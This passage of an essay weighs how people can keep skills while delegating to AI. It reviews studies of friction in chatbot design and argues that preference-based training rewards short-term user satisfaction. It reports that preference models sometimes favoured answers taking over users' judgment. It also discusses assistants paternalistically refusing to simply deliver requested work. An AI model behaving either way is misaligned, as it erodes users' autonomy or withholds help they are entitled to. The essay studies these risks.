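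An unaided day also lets the analyst compare how long the report takes now with how long it took three months ago. A simple log would help, because memory alone may not be reliable. In research that Kewenig and colleagues describe, people became significantly worse within a week at telling which ideas had been their own and which had come from AI.

The specialists also found quicker ways to stay alert. One reviewed a case without AI after three instant approvals in a row. In another team, everyone guessed what the system would propose before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. These methods use up almost none of the time the system saves. They are sensible to try, but the only evidence for them so far is that their users like them.

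Someone could also give the assistant a standing instruction, such as "ask me for my own draft before you write one", though this has not been tested. It would move the decision to a calmer time, as the phone limits did, and the analyst would have to override it openly, which makes a breach hard to overlook. But overriding it might take only one sentence, so it is closer to a reminder than to a locked account. It would probably be most useful to people who delegate without thinking about it.

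### Building the effort into the software

Designers can build some of this effort into an assistant so that users don't have to remember a rule. Kewenig and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half had to specify their goal and readers and break the task into parts before the AI would produce a draft.

Their briefs scored 0.29 standard deviations higher but took 28 minutes instead of 16. On the second brief, with the extra steps removed, they still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher and took no longer than the others. Yet they rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding. A second AI model, calibrated against human ratings, did most of the grading. Participants still had AI for the second brief, so the experiment shows that they had learned to use AI better but did not test whether they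 could write better without it.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested harsher obstacles. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with versions that were harder to use. One version answered only with questions, and another hid its answer again after 15 seconds. All six versions increased people's workload and the time they took, and also strengthened their sense that the writing was their own.

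Later in the session, people tried to reproduce their paragraphs from memory. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.38 for the paragraph written with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 for the one written with a chatbot that asked questions, and 0.88 for the one they wrote alone. Most of the other chatbot versions also improved recall, but one that made people draft their own answer before seeing the chatbot's did not. This is some evidence against trying first, although remembering a paragraph for less than an hour is a narrow test.

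On average, people also took longer with each of these versions than alone. For a paragraph this short, someone who wants to stay involved would do better to write without the chatbot. Obstacles make more sense for longer tasks in which the AI contributes something the person couldn't easily produce.

Some participants evaded the obstacles. In a version that required prompts of at least 20 words, one person padded theirs with repeated letters. Chen and Gero had also considered imposing a long wait for each answer, but dropped the idea before the experiment because the wait seemed too long for a short exchange and likely to feel like a punishment.

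A short delay would do little to help a present-biased person, because the effort they want to avoid would still fall this morning. The delay would have to be much longer for them to make the decision in advance. For example, the analyst's employer could require staff to request AI drafts by the previous evening. This rule is also untested, and it would be a nuisance whenever urgent work came up.

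### Training on immediate approval

Companies have little reason to add helpful obstacles if doing so lowers their user ratings, and the same ratings can influence how an assistant behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate or compare answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that this second model scores highly.

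*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that such training favours short-term satisfaction. A rater can tell whether an answer was quick, clear and pleasant, but not whether a year of similar answers will leave the user less able to think or write. The ratings therefore reward answers that save effort now, even if they weaken those abilities later. Training would then make the assistant's answers reproduce the user's internality, meaning the harm to their later self that they overlook when they choose.

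Denton and colleagues support this argument with existing literature, not a new experiment, and don't claim that training alone causes the harms they list. Sharma and colleagues tested one step of the argument by writing 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgment, then checking which answers a preference model scored higher. Even a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave higher scores to answers that took over the user's judgment. The prompts were designed to provoke this, so the test doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Developers also train assistants on more than user ratings, including written principles for how the assistant should behave.

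Training on a later signal wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Denton and colleagues point out that recommendation platforms made a similar change when they stopped relying on clicks and began to reward long-term use, which can be a sign of either satisfaction or addiction. A better signal might be how well users do without the assistant, or what they say about it months later, but both are slow to collect and hard to trace to particular answers.

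If an analyst asks for a finished report and the assistant insists on teaching them to write one, it replaces the analyst's judgment about what is good for them with its own, which is one of the harms critics worry about. Denton and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism and do not want to replace present preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. Letting users say in advance what kind of help they want would avoid part of the problem, though it would favour what they wanted when planning over what they want when facing a deadline.

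### When a rule costs more than it saves

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which few people miss now that satellite navigation is available. They count a lost skill as a loss of power over one's life only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. An analyst who no longer remembers how to format a table has lost a skill they probably wouldn't make an effort to keep.

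The case for practice is stronger when people need the skill to check the AI's work or to carry on without it. One dosimetrist thought that her hospital would struggle if the planning system failed for a week. If so, the hospital benefits from her practice as much as she does, and leaving it to her willpower is odd. The hospital could schedule the practice during working hours, as the specialists suggested when they proposed monthly exercises without AI.

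A strict rule also gives up the time AI would save. If AI saves the analyst an hour on each of 200 reports, refusing to use it adds 200 hours of work. Writing one report in five without AI adds 40 hours and still saves the other 160. Even those 40 hours may be wasted if the analyst is about to move into a job with no reports to write, but an analyst who hopes to become an editor might want to write most of the reports without AI.

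Nobody yet knows how quickly the analyst's skill will fade, so a rule with a review date is safer than a permanent one. They could write every Friday's report alone for three months and record how long each one takes and how good it is. If neither gets worse, they can relax the rule. If their reports do get worse, they can weigh that decline against the hours that delegation frees.
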